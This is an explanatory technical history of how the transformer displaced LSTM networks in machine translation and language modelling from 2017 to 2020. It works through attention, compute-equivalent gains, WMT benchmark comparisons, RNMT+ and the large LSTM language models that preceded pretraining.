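# How transformers displaced LSTMs between 2017 and 2020, and whether it was a jump in AI progress

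## Recurrent networks, transformers and how the two are compared

The transformer is a neural network architecture that researchers at Google published in 2017. Over the next three years it replaced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, as the standard architecture for machine translation and for language modelling, the task of predicting the next word of a text. The LSTM dates from 1997, and in 2017 LSTMs and closely related networks still had the best results on both tasks. People who forecast AI progress cite the switch as a precedent for one architecture suddenly overtaking another.

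Both architectures are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training changes the parameters gradually until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. Both architectures treat text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. They differ in how information from an early token reaches a later one.

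### The recurrent network and its memory

A recurrent neural network reads one token at a time and carries a vector of fixed length, the hidden state, from each step to the next:

$$h_t = F(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for token $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the state after the previous token, and $F$ is the same function at every step. The state has the same length after 500 tokens as after 5, so everything the network retains from the text must fit in it.

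Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences. Training traces an error in the output back to the parameters that contributed to it. In a recurrent network, the error signal passes back through every step, and each step multiplies it by some factor. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) explains that the signal explodes if these factors are above 1 and vanishes exponentially if they are below 1. The paper gives the example of the logistic sigmoid, a common function that keeps a unit's output within a fixed range, whose slope is at most 0.25. Through a single connection of weight 1, the error signal therefore shrinks at least fourfold per step, so less than a millionth of it is left after ten steps. A signal this weak makes it hard for the network to learn that a word ten places back mattered.

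Their remedy was a memory cell whose content passes from step to step without shrinking. In the modern notation of Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, a paper that Hochreiter co-wrote, the update is

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,z_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\,\psi(c_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the content of the cell and $z_t$ is the candidate for new content. The other three quantities are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step from the current token and the previous hidden state. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters the cell, the forget gate $f_t$ how much of the old content survives, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the content reaches the rest of the network. The function $\psi$ squashes the content into a limited range.

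Suppose the cell holds 0.8 and the candidate is −0.5. If $f_t = 1$ and $i_t = 0$, the cell still holds 0.8 after the step, whatever the new token was. If $f_t = 0$ and $i_t = 1$, the candidate replaces the old value and the cell holds −0.5. A forget gate that stays at 0.99 leaves 37% of the original content after a hundred steps, and the error signal passed back through the cell shrinks at the same rate.

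The 1997 design had no forget gate, which amounts to fixing $f_t$ at 1. It could bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps on artificial tasks, but on an unbroken stream of input the cell's content could grow without limit until the network failed. *Learning to forget* (2000) introduced the forget gate to let the cell reset itself.

### Attention, with recurrence and then without it

In 2014 researchers began to build whole translation systems out of such networks. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) used two LSTMs. The first encoded the source sentence as a single fixed-size vector, and the second generated the translation from it. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that the single vector was a bottleneck, because it had to represent a long sentence in the same space as a short one.

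Their model kept the hidden state from every position in the source sentence. Before writing each output word, it scored every position by how well it matched the current state of the network producing the translation, converted the scores into weights that sum to 1, and took the weighted average of the stored states, a method called attention. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score (a measure of translation quality) on English-to-French translation from 17.82 to 26.75, and quality no longer fell sharply on long sentences. The models with and without attention were both recurrent and used gated units somewhat simpler than LSTM cells.

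So attention was already three years old when Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, presented the transformer. By their own account nearly all earlier uses had paired it with a recurrent network, and their step was to take the recurrent network away. What remains is mostly self-attention, in which the positions of one sequence draw on each other directly. From its own vector each position computes a query, a key and a value, three further vectors. Stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, they enter the formula

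$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^T$ compares every query with every key. Softmax then turns each row of scores into weights, by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total for the row.

This example uses invented numbers to compute the new vector for "barked" in the sentence "The dog barked". Here $d_k = 4$, so the divisor is 2. The query for "barked" is (2, 0, 1, 1).

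| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| dog | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 1) |
| barked | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The powers of $e$ are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives the weights. The new vector is 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1), or about (0.33, 0.91). About two thirds of the weight falls on "dog", as one might hope in a trained network, where a verb's new vector would include information about its subject.

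The other two words go through the same calculation with their own queries, and all three calculations can run at the same time. A weighted average ignores word order, so the transformer adds a vector that encodes position to each token's vector. It also runs several attention operations in parallel (eight in the 2017 model), with different learned queries, keys and values. When the task is to predict the next word, it gives all later positions a weight of zero so that the model can't use the word it is supposed to predict.

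That last device allows parallel training on text. The whole passage is already known during training, so the network can predict every position at once. A trained transformer still generates new text one token at a time, much as an LSTM does.

### Steps and operations

For a sequence of $n$ tokens with vectors of length $d$, Vaswani and colleagues compared the two kinds of layer by the growth of their costs, leaving out constant factors:

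| | Recurrent layer | Self-attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that must run in sequence | $n$ | constant |
| Operations per layer | $n \cdot d^2$ | $n^2 \cdot d$ |
| Longest path between two tokens | $n$ | constant |
| Operations for $n=50$, $d=512$ | 13.1 million | 1.3 million |
| Operations for $n=2{,}048$, $d=512$ | 0.54 billion | 2.1 billion |

Self-attention takes less computation than a recurrent layer when the sequence has fewer positions than each vector has dimensions, as was the case for most sentences in translation. It takes more when the sequence is longer than that, because it compares every pair of positions.

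The operation counts make the transformer look slightly more efficient than it is, though, because they leave out the matrix multiplications at each position, which usually dominate. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts a standard transformer layer at about $12d^2$ parameters. An LSTM layer of the same width has about $8d^2$, with two $d \times d$ matrices for each of the three gates and for the candidate. At moderate lengths, the two therefore do broadly similar amounts of arithmetic per token. The large difference is in the first row of the table. An LSTM can't compute its fiftieth state before its forty-ninth, so its training time grows in proportion to $n$ however much parallel hardware is available (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

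### How to measure the difference

The basic score for a language model is its loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a test text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1 in 20 has a loss of 3.0. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, here 20, and is in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Lower is better for both measures, but both depend on the test text and how it is split into tokens, so perplexities from different benchmarks can't be compared.

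BLEU scores machine translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with human translations. If 7 of the 10 words in a machine's output also occur in the human version, the single-word overlap is 70%. BLEU combines this with the overlaps for runs of two, three and four words, and lowers the score of translations that are too short. It's a crude measure, since a good translation in different words scores badly.

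Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it at about 6 FLOP per parameter per token of training text, two for the prediction and four for the backward pass that adjusts the parameters. Training a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens therefore takes about $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP.

A scaling law connects loss to scale. The usual form is a power law,

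$$L = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

in which $C$ is training compute (or model size, or data), $L_\infty$ is a floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself, $A$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is the scaling exponent. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the part of the loss above the floor falls along a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. The exponents are small. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted transformers without a floor, found that doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Their exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89, which would take a model from a loss of 3.0 to 2.67 and from a perplexity of 20 to about 14.5. These are fits to a finite range of experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the slope can differ from one range to another.

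Differences in loss are hard to interpret by themselves, so researchers often convert them into differences in compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) introduced the term "compute-equivalent gain" for this measure. If the old method needs $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP to reach a loss that the new one reaches with $10^{18}$, the gain is 3. Because the exponents are so small, modest improvements in loss convert into large gains. On a curve with $\alpha = 0.05$ and no floor, a method that lowers the loss by 5% at every scale has a gain of 2.8.

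That gain of 2.8 is the same for small and large models, because the two curves have the same exponent and run parallel. Curves with different exponents drift apart. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, accordingly treat the gain as a function of compute, $G(C)$, where the new method with compute $C/G(C)$ matches the old one with compute $C$. If both curves have the same floor, setting the two losses equal gives

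$$G(C) = \left(\frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\alpha_{\text{new}}} C^{\,1-\alpha_{\text{old}}/\alpha_{\text{new}}}$$

If the two exponents are equal, the power of $C$ is zero and the gain is constant. If, to take made-up numbers, the exponents were 0.05 for the old method and 0.10 for the new one, the gain would grow as the square root of compute, so a budget 100 times larger would multiply the gain by ten. An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain varies with compute.

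When an improvement depends on scale, the size of the gain depends a good deal on whether one starts from the old method's budget or the new one's. Suppose the two invented curves meet at 1 unit of compute. The old method with 10,000 units then matches the new one with 100, a gain of 100. But the new method with 10,000 units matches the old one with 100 million, a gain of 10,000. Gundlach and colleagues start from the old method's budget, while the 2023 definition is based on the new method's. If the old method levels off before reaching the target, no amount of compute will get it there, and the gain has no finite value.

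### The question for forecasters

Whether the switch from LSTMs to transformers raised capability suddenly or moved the field onto a different scaling curve affects how far past progress can serve as a guide. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, but that rate may not hold at every compute budget. If the transformer was a sudden jump, another architecture could produce one too, perhaps with little warning and from a developer nobody was watching. If it was a move to a steeper curve, most of the gain came later, as developers spent more on training, and small early experiments would have understated it. Limits on compute would then slow progress in algorithms as well. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*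 argues on this ground that a legal cap on the size of training runs would hold back AI development more than the usual estimates imply.

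## Machine translation: how fast the switch was and how much compute it saved

Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer for translation, so it was first compared directly with the LSTM on that task. The usual tests came from WMT, an annual machine translation conference and competition. Researchers trained their systems on sentence pairs from its 2014 edition, about 4.5 million for English to German and 36 million for English to French, and compared BLEU scores on the same news sentences.

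The system transformers had to beat was Google Neural Machine Translation (GNMT), which Le and Schuster announced in September 2016 in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*. It replaced phrase-based translation, which cuts a sentence into words and short phrases and translates them largely independently. GNMT read the source sentence through eight layers of LSTM cells and wrote the translation through another eight, with attention connecting them. From the day of the announcement, it handled every Chinese-to-English request, about 18 million a day. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), the technical paper on GNMT, reports that human raters found about 60% fewer errors in its translations than in the phrase-based system's on several popular language pairs. Training GNMT took roughly a week.

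### Three dates for the switch

Judged by the best published score, the switch came in one step in June 2017, at least for English to German. The larger of the two transformers that Vaswani and colleagues trained scored 28.4. The best earlier result was 26.36, from an ensemble, a group of separately trained models that translate together by averaging their predictions. The lead was less clear for English to French, where the conference version of the paper reports a score of 41.0. That beat every earlier single model but fell short of two ensembles, which scored 41.16 and 41.29. The preprint version reports 41.8 for the same 3.5 days of training, which would be a clear record.

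A recurrent network regained the lead once, in April 2018, when *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018) described one that narrowly beat the transformer on both language pairs in the paper's own tests. Within months, a transformer in *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Edunov and colleagues, 2018) reached 29.3 for German and 43.2 for French.

Entrants to the WMT competition took about a year to switch to the transformer, which came too late for the 2017 round. *The University of Edinburgh’s Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (Sennrich, Birch and colleagues, 2017) describes entries in 12 translation directions, all using recurrent networks with attention. A year later, the organisers' report, *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2018), listed 29 systems based on the transformer, about three quarters of those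 counted. Of the rest, four used the older encoder-decoder design with attention, three were phrase-based and two relied on hand-written rules.

The count makes the field look more cleanly divided than it was, because several teams mixed architectures. The Edinburgh team of Haddow, Bogoychev and colleagues was the only one to enter all 14 translation tasks in 2018, and for most of them it used ensembles of deep recurrent networks alone. For Estonian and Finnish, it combined two recurrent networks with two transformers. Stahlberg, de Gispert and Byrne (2018), in *The University of Cambridge’s Machine Translation Systems for WMT18*, added a recurrent, a convolutional and a phrase-based model to their transformers and got small but consistent gains over strong transformer ensembles. Microsoft trained a large transformer with an updated version of the recipe that Edinburgh had used for its recurrent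 networks in 2017.

Translation products switched to transformers at very different speeds. ModernMT, a translation company, was already offering a transformer-based system in July 2018, according to Bojar and colleagues. Google replaced only half of GNMT, and not until about 2020. *Recent Advances in Google Translate* (Caswell and Liang, June 2020) reported that the service now used a transformer as its encoder, which reads the source sentence, but still used a recurrent network as its decoder, which writes the translation.

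Google's reasons had to do with the compute needed to run the system. Its tests suggested that most of the transformer's gain in quality came from the encoder, and that a transformer decoder was not significantly better than a recurrent one. The recurrent decoder was also much faster in use, because it carries a state of fixed size from word to word, whereas a transformer decoder has to attend to everything it has written so far for each new word. This extra work adds up in a service that answers millions of requests a day, but a benchmark that measures only BLEU and training compute doesn't include it.

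The new models scored an average of 5 BLEU points higher than GNMT across more than 100 languages, about the same gain as GNMT had brought over phrase-based translation. Google had also collected cleaner training data, added synthetic translations and trained a single giant model on all the languages together. Caswell and Liang give only the combined gain, so it doesn't show how much the transformer contributed.

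In 2019, researchers had moved on from GNMT, the LSTM system, but MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for hardware that trains AI models, still included it as a reference alongside a transformer. GNMT had the lower target score. *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods* (2019) explains that it was kept because results on it may carry over to other recurrent networks in general use.

### Training compute in the 2017 comparison

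Vaswani and colleagues set their results beside those of earlier systems, with an estimate of the compute that went into training each one. These are all their figures, with the French score from the conference version:

| System | Kind | BLEU, German | BLEU, French | FLOP, German | FLOP, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteNet | Convolutional | 23.75 | – | – | – |
| Deep-Att + PosUnk | LSTM | – | 39.2 | – | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
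| GNMT + RL | LSTM | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | Convolutional | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| MoE | LSTM with mixture of experts | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Deep-Att + PosUnk ensemble | LSTM | – | 40.4 | – | 8.0 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT + RL ensemble | LSTM | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | Convolutional | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
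| Transformer (base) | Self-attention | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer (big) | Self-attention | 28.4 | 41.0 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

"RL" means that Google refined GNMT with reinforcement learning. Convolutional networks process text in windows of neighbouring words and, like transformers, can handle all positions at once. A mixture of experts contains many sub-networks and runs only a few for each token.

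Two headline figures in the forecasting debate come from this table, a compute saving of about 100x for German and about 10x for French. Both are rounded to the nearest power of ten. For German, the base transformer beat the GNMT ensemble with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP against 1.8 × 10²⁰, a ratio of 55, which rounds to 100. For French, the base transformer scored below every other system, so the comparison has to use the big transformer. It beat the mixture-of-experts system with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP against 1.2 × 10²⁰, a ratio of 5.2, which rounds to 10.

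Most of the difference between the two languages comes from which model the transformer is compared with. The German figure uses an ensemble. Every ensemble in the table used about eight times as much compute as the single model and scored only 0.8 to 1.7 points higher. The French figure uses a single model, because the transformer didn't beat the best ensembles in the conference version.

The transformer's compute savings were similar for German and French when it was compared with the same kind of system. Compared with GNMT and the mixture-of-experts system as single models, the saving was 6x to 7x for German and 5x to 6x for French. Compared with the GNMT and ConvS2S ensembles, it was 23x to 55x for German and, if one accepts the preprint's score of 41.8, about 50x for French. These are all minimum figures because the transformer also scored higher in each case.

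One participant in the debate recalculated the savings in several other ways and got anything from no speedup to more than 300x. The table above is enough to reproduce that spread:

| Method | German | French |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU per FLOP, big transformer against the single mixture-of-experts system | 0.95x | 5.3x |
| BLEU per FLOP, big transformer against the ConvS2S ensemble | 3.6x | 52x |
| BLEU per FLOP, base transformer against the single mixture-of-experts system | 6.4x | 34x |
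| BLEU per FLOP, base transformer against the ConvS2S ensemble | 24x | 336x |
| Extra BLEU per extra FLOP, transformer against GNMT | 5.2x | 114x |

The first four rows divide each system's score by its training compute. This is a poor measure because the first 25 points of BLEU take far less compute than the next three, so the ratio favors small models. By this measure, the base transformer is about six times as good as the big one. The 336x for French is for a model that scored 38.1, three points below the ensemble it is compared with. The 0.95x for German makes the big transformer look slightly worse than the mixture-of-experts system, although the transformer scored 2.4 points higher with slightly more compute.

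The last row is an attempt to allow for diminishing returns. Moving from the base to the big transformer took 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and added 1.1 points for German. Moving from one GNMT to an ensemble took 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP and added 1.7 points, or about five times as much compute per extra point. However, the big transformer was a single larger model, while the ensemble combined eight GNMTs. A single larger GNMT might have made better use of the extra compute.

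That leaves the like-for-like ratios of 5x to 7x as the most reasonable reading of the table for single models, but they have weaknesses too. Vaswani and colleagues estimated the number of operations by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs (the processors that did the training) and by an assumed speed for each type of GPU. For the big transformer, 3.5 days on eight GPUs at 9.5 trillion operations per second gives 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. This method counts idle GPU time as computing. Recurrent networks are prone to leaving GPUs partly idle, because each step has to wait for the one before.

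The scores are also less comparable than they look. Ott and colleagues note that the German transformer was trained on WMT's 2016 data and ConvS2S on the 2014 data, although Vaswani and colleagues say they used the 2014 data. This probably matters little, since Chen and colleagues later trained both architectures on the same sentences and still found the big transformer 2.9 points ahead. The scoring method can matter more. Ott and colleagues' French system scored 43.2 with one standard way of splitting the text into words and 41.4 with another, a difference larger than most of the gaps in the table.

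Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, separately compared the compute a transformer needs to match an older system's score with the compute the older system used. They estimated that the transformer needed 9 times less than GNMT and 61 times less than the 2014 sequence-to-sequence system, which had no attention. The larger figure covers three years of work, including the introduction of attention, so it shouldn't be credited to the transformer alone. Dividing 61 by 9 suggests that the compute needed for translation had already fallen about sevenfold between 2014 and 2016, while these systems still used recurrent networks. This is only a rough guide, because the two ratios refer to different levels of quality.

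Either way, translation progressed quickly. Hernandez and Brown's figures imply that the compute needed to reach a given score halved every six months from 2014 to 2017, and every four months in the final year, compared with every 16 months in image recognition. For language modelling, Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain at about 7x, close to the 9x for translation.

All of these ratios are for quality that the old system had already reached, so they don't show how much compute GNMT would have needed to score 28.4 on German. Hernandez and Brown point out that compute savings on results no earlier system has achieved can be much larger and usually go unobserved.

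### A recurrent network with the transformer's training techniques

In the 2017 comparison, the transformer differed from older models in both architecture and training recipe. Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the two. Their team at Google included six of the eight people who wrote the transformer paper, so there is no obvious reason to suspect that their transformer baseline was weak.

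They began with GNMT and gave it the methods that had come with the transformer. Four mattered most:

- **Label smoothing** trains the network to leave a little probability for words other than the correct one, so that it becomes less overconfident.
- **Multi-head attention** lets the decoder look at the source sentence in several ways at once, where GNMT had a single attention operation.
- **Layer normalisation** rescales the values inside each layer to keep training stable.
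- **Synchronous training** makes all the GPUs finish their share of a batch before the parameters change. It needs a learning rate that starts low and warms up.

They also rebuilt the encoder with six layers that read the sentence in both directions, and called the result RNMT+. It had no self-attention, and its encoder and decoder were still stacks of LSTM cells.

| | GNMT | Transformer (big) | RNMT+ |
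|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, English to German | 24.67 | 27.94 | 28.49 |
| BLEU, English to French | 38.95 | 40.73 | 41.00 |
| Parameters | – | 375.4 million | 378.9 million |
| Operations per sentence pair, forward pass | – | 31.2 billion | 28.1 billion |
| Sentence pairs per second on each GPU | – | 50 | 30 |
| GPU-hours to train, German | – | 768 | 1,280 |
| GPU-hours to train, French | – | 1,920 | 3,840 |

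The GPU-hours are the training times that Chen and colleagues report multiplied by the number of GPUs, which was 16 for the transformer and 32 for RNMT+. They took the GNMT scores from Google's 2016 paper rather than retraining the model. Descriptions of GNMT's size range from about 160 million to 380 million parameters.

RNMT+ closed the whole gap in quality between GNMT and the transformer. For German, the transformer was 3.27 points ahead of GNMT, and RNMT+ was 3.82 ahead. For French, the leads were 1.78 and 2.05. It is safer to call this a tie than a victory for the LSTM. RNMT+ led the transformer by only 0.27 points in French, about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the transformer's own score, which was 0.19 over the evaluations that the team averaged. RNMT+ was also the model that the team had set out to improve.

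Chen and colleagues also made their transformer's feed-forward layers twice as wide as those in the 2017 paper, which accounts for most of the increase from 213 million parameters to 375 million. Their model still scored lower than the published 28.4 for German, because they averaged over many evaluations and left out several steps that raise BLEU, one of them by about 0.6 points. They scored both architectures the same way, so the comparison between them is fair in that respect.

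The team removed the techniques one at a time and retrained the models on French to measure what each contributed. RNMT+ lost 1.32 points without synchronous training, nearly three quarters of the original gap between GNMT and the transformer. It lost 0.67 without label smoothing and 0.56 without multi-head attention. The transformer depended on the techniques at least as much. It lost 0.90 points without multi-head attention and became unstable without synchronous training. Neither architecture could train without layer normalisation unless the team retuned other settings.

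So at this size, the training recipe accounts for roughly all of the transformer's lead in translation quality, if "recipe" is defined broadly enough to include multi-head attention, which came from the transformer, and the new encoder, which was a design change. But those BLEU scores did not require replacing recurrence with self-attention, the transformer's defining change. If the GNMT team had known the recipe in 2016, the 2017 record would have looked much less dramatic.

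Self-attention did make training faster on each GPU. RNMT+ took slightly less arithmetic per sentence pair than the transformer and about as many passes through the data. Over a full training run, it needed about 8% fewer operations for French and 18% fewer for German, if the backward pass takes the same multiple of the forward pass's operations in both models. Yet it used twice as many GPU-hours for French and 1.7 times as many for German. A GPU running RNMT+ did only about 54% as much of this arithmetic per second as one running the transformer. The team compensated by using twice as many GPUs for RNMT+, so the two models finished in similar time.

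This also helps interpret the 2017 table, which measured GPU time. If GNMT and the mixture-of-experts system used GPUs as inefficiently as RNMT+ did, the transformer's 5x to 7x saving in GPU time would be only about 3x or 4x in arithmetic. Better training techniques could plausibly explain the rest, since RNMT+ needed no more arithmetic than the transformer. Halving GPU time still saves money for anyone paying for the GPUs.

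Chen and colleagues then combined parts of the two systems. On French, a transformer encoder with an RNMT+ decoder scored 41.12, and the reverse combination scored 39.92. The team concluded that the transformer was better at encoding the source text and the recurrent network was better at generating the translation. The evidence for the encoder claim is weaker than for the decoder claim. Replacing the recurrent encoder with a transformer encoder raised the score by 0.81 when the decoder was a transformer, but by only 0.12, which is within the noise, when the decoder was recurrent.

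Two hybrid models scored higher than either the pure transformer or the pure recurrent model. One stacked transformer layers on top of a trained recurrent encoder and reached 41.67 BLEU for French and 28.62 for German. The other ran both kinds of encoder side by side and joined their outputs, reaching 41.66 and 28.84. Part of the gain may come from the hybrids' larger size. Google Translate later adopted a simpler combination, a transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder.

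### Making the same transformer train faster

Training techniques kept improving after the switch, and the savings were as large as those from the new architecture. Ott and colleagues kept the big transformer's design but changed how they trained it. They did most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which made training 2.9 times as fast. They then raised the batch from 25,000 tokens to about 400,000, doubled the learning rate and used the freed memory to give each GPU more work at a time. Together, these changes cut the time to reach a fixed perplexity on the same eight GPUs from 1,429 minutes to 294, a 4.9x speedup.

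Nearly all of this speedup came from the GPUs processing tokens faster, since the faster run still processed about 3.8 billion tokens, compared with 4.8 billion for the slower one. A FLOP count would therefore leave out most of the improvement. The methods weren't specific to transformers. Chen and colleagues had already trained RNMT+ with large batches across many GPUs, and 16-bit arithmetic speeds up the large matrix multiplications that both architectures depend on.

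With 128 GPUs, Ott and colleagues cut the same run to 32 minutes. That made it practical to train on far more text, and they added about 140 million sentence pairs from the web for German and 129 million for French. The German score rose from 29.3 to 29.8, while the French score fell from 43.2 to 42.1. At this model size, thirty times more data of that quality did little to improve translation.

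## Language modelling: from LSTM records to GPT-3

Language modelling switched to transformers later than translation did. For a year after the transformer paper of June 2017, nearly all the best-known language models were still LSTMs. LSTMs were also the first to show how much a model trained to predict text could help with other tasks. Transformers took over between June 2018 and early 2019, and most of the growth in training compute came after that.

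### The large LSTMs of 2016 and 2017

The largest LSTM language models came from Google. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues trained LSTMs on the One Billion Word Benchmark, about 800 million words of news text with the sentences in random order. Their best single model lowered the record perplexity from 51.3 to 30.0, and an ensemble reached 23.7. Bigger LSTMs did better, and the best were the largest that fit in a GPU's memory. Training took three weeks on 32 GPUs.

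That model had just over a billion parameters, and a close variant had 1.8 billion, but most of them were used in very little computation. The benchmark has a vocabulary of 793,471 words. A language model normally stores one vector for each word as input (the embedding) and another for predicting it (the output layer). With 1,024 numbers per vector, the embedding and the output layer each take more than 800 million parameters. The recurrent layers had only 151 million.

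In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues put a mixture of experts between two LSTM layers. Their models sent each word to only four experts out of hundreds or thousands, so the number of parameters could grow without much more computation per word. After ten passes through the benchmark, their best model had a perplexity of 28.0, compared with 34.7 for the 1.8-billion-parameter LSTM, which used slightly more computation per word.

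They also trained a model with 137 billion parameters on 100 billion words from Google's news collection. Its two LSTM layers had just 512 units each and about 4 million parameters in total. The model did slightly worse than a version with half as many experts. Comparing it with GPT-3 would be misleading, because GPT-3 uses nearly all of its 175 billion parameters on every token.

OpenAI's best-known LSTM was much smaller, but nearly all of it was recurrent. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a single layer of 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of 82 million Amazon reviews. They used the variant from *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling* (Krause, Murray and colleagues, 2016) because it learned faster in their trials. In this variant, each possible input has its own way of updating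 the state. Training took about a month on four GPUs.

| Model | Recurrent layers | Experts | Embedding and output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jozefowicz, two-layer LSTM | 151 million | – | 1.6 billion | 1.8 billion |
| Jozefowicz, best single model | 151 million | – | 0.9 billion | 1.04 billion |
| Shazeer, best model on the benchmark | 76 million | 4.3 billion | 1.6 billion | 6.0 billion |
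| Shazeer, most experts | 4 million | 137.6 billion | 0.1 billion | 137.7 billion |
| OpenAI review model | about 82 million | – | very few | about 82 million |

The figures for the recurrent part of Shazeer's models are calculated from the layer dimensions. By this count, the recurrent part of Google's language models got smaller after 2016, as part of the computation moved to the mixture-of-experts layers.

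The OpenAI model became known for its "sentiment neuron", one of its 4,096 units, which tracked whether a review was positive or negative although nobody had labelled the training text. A simple classifier using the model's state as input labelled 91.8% of movie-review sentences correctly, compared with 90.2% for the previous best, an ensemble of 30 models. On a larger collection of Yelp reviews, though, accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. Radford's team called this a capacity ceiling and suspected that training only on product reviews was part of the cause.

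### Well-tuned LSTMs beat newer designs

By 2017 several new recurrent networks seemed to beat the LSTM on small benchmarks. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared the LSTM with two of them, the recurrent highway network and a cell designed by an automated search. They gave all three architectures the same number of parameters and used a program to tune the settings of each, which took on the order of a thousand training runs per model.

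| Perplexity at 24 million parameters | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Automatically designed cell | 59.7 | 69.8 |
| Recurrent highway network | 62.2 | 75.6 |

Penn Treebank has about a million words of newspaper text, and WikiText-2 is about twice as large. Earlier papers had ranked the models in the opposite order on Penn Treebank, with perplexities of 69.0 for a 28-million-parameter LSTM, 65.4 for the highway network and 64.0 for the automatically designed cell. Melis and colleagues estimated that a gap of 1.0 was large enough to be reliable, so most of the differences they found are real. The newer designs had looked better mainly because their inventors had tuned them more carefully than the LSTMs used for comparison.

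A month later, *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017) reached 57.3 and 65.8 with an ordinary three-layer LSTM. It relied on regularisation, meaning methods that keep a network from memorising its training text. One of these methods switches off randomly chosen recurrent weights during training. The Penn Treebank version of the model, called AWD-LSTM, had 24 million parameters, about 20 million of them recurrent, and went through the training text 750 times.

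Neither team tested the transformer, which was only one or two months old. But anyone who had followed this work had good reason to doubt the next report that an architecture had beaten the LSTM.

### Pretraining began with LSTMs

Pretraining means training a model on a large amount of unlabelled text before adapting it to a task with few labelled examples. The two best-known pretrained systems of early 2018 were LSTMs, though pretraining is now closely associated with transformers.

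The first was ULMFiT, which Howard and Ruder presented in January 2018 in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*. They trained an AWD-LSTM to predict 103 million words of Wikipedia, trained it further on text from the target task, and then fine-tuned it to classify that text. This reduced errors by 18–24% on most of six standard datasets. On movie reviews, a model given 100 labelled examples did as well as one trained from scratch on 1,000, or on 10,000 if the first model could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews. Much of the contribution was the fine-tuning method, which unfroze the layers one at a time so that the model did not forget what it had learned. Howard and Ruder expected better language models to improve the results further.

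ELMo followed in February. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, trained one LSTM to read forwards and another to read backwards, froze both, and fed their internal states into existing systems as extra information about each word. This set new records on all six tasks they tried. On SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a Wikipedia passage, their baseline's score rose from 81.1 to 85.8.

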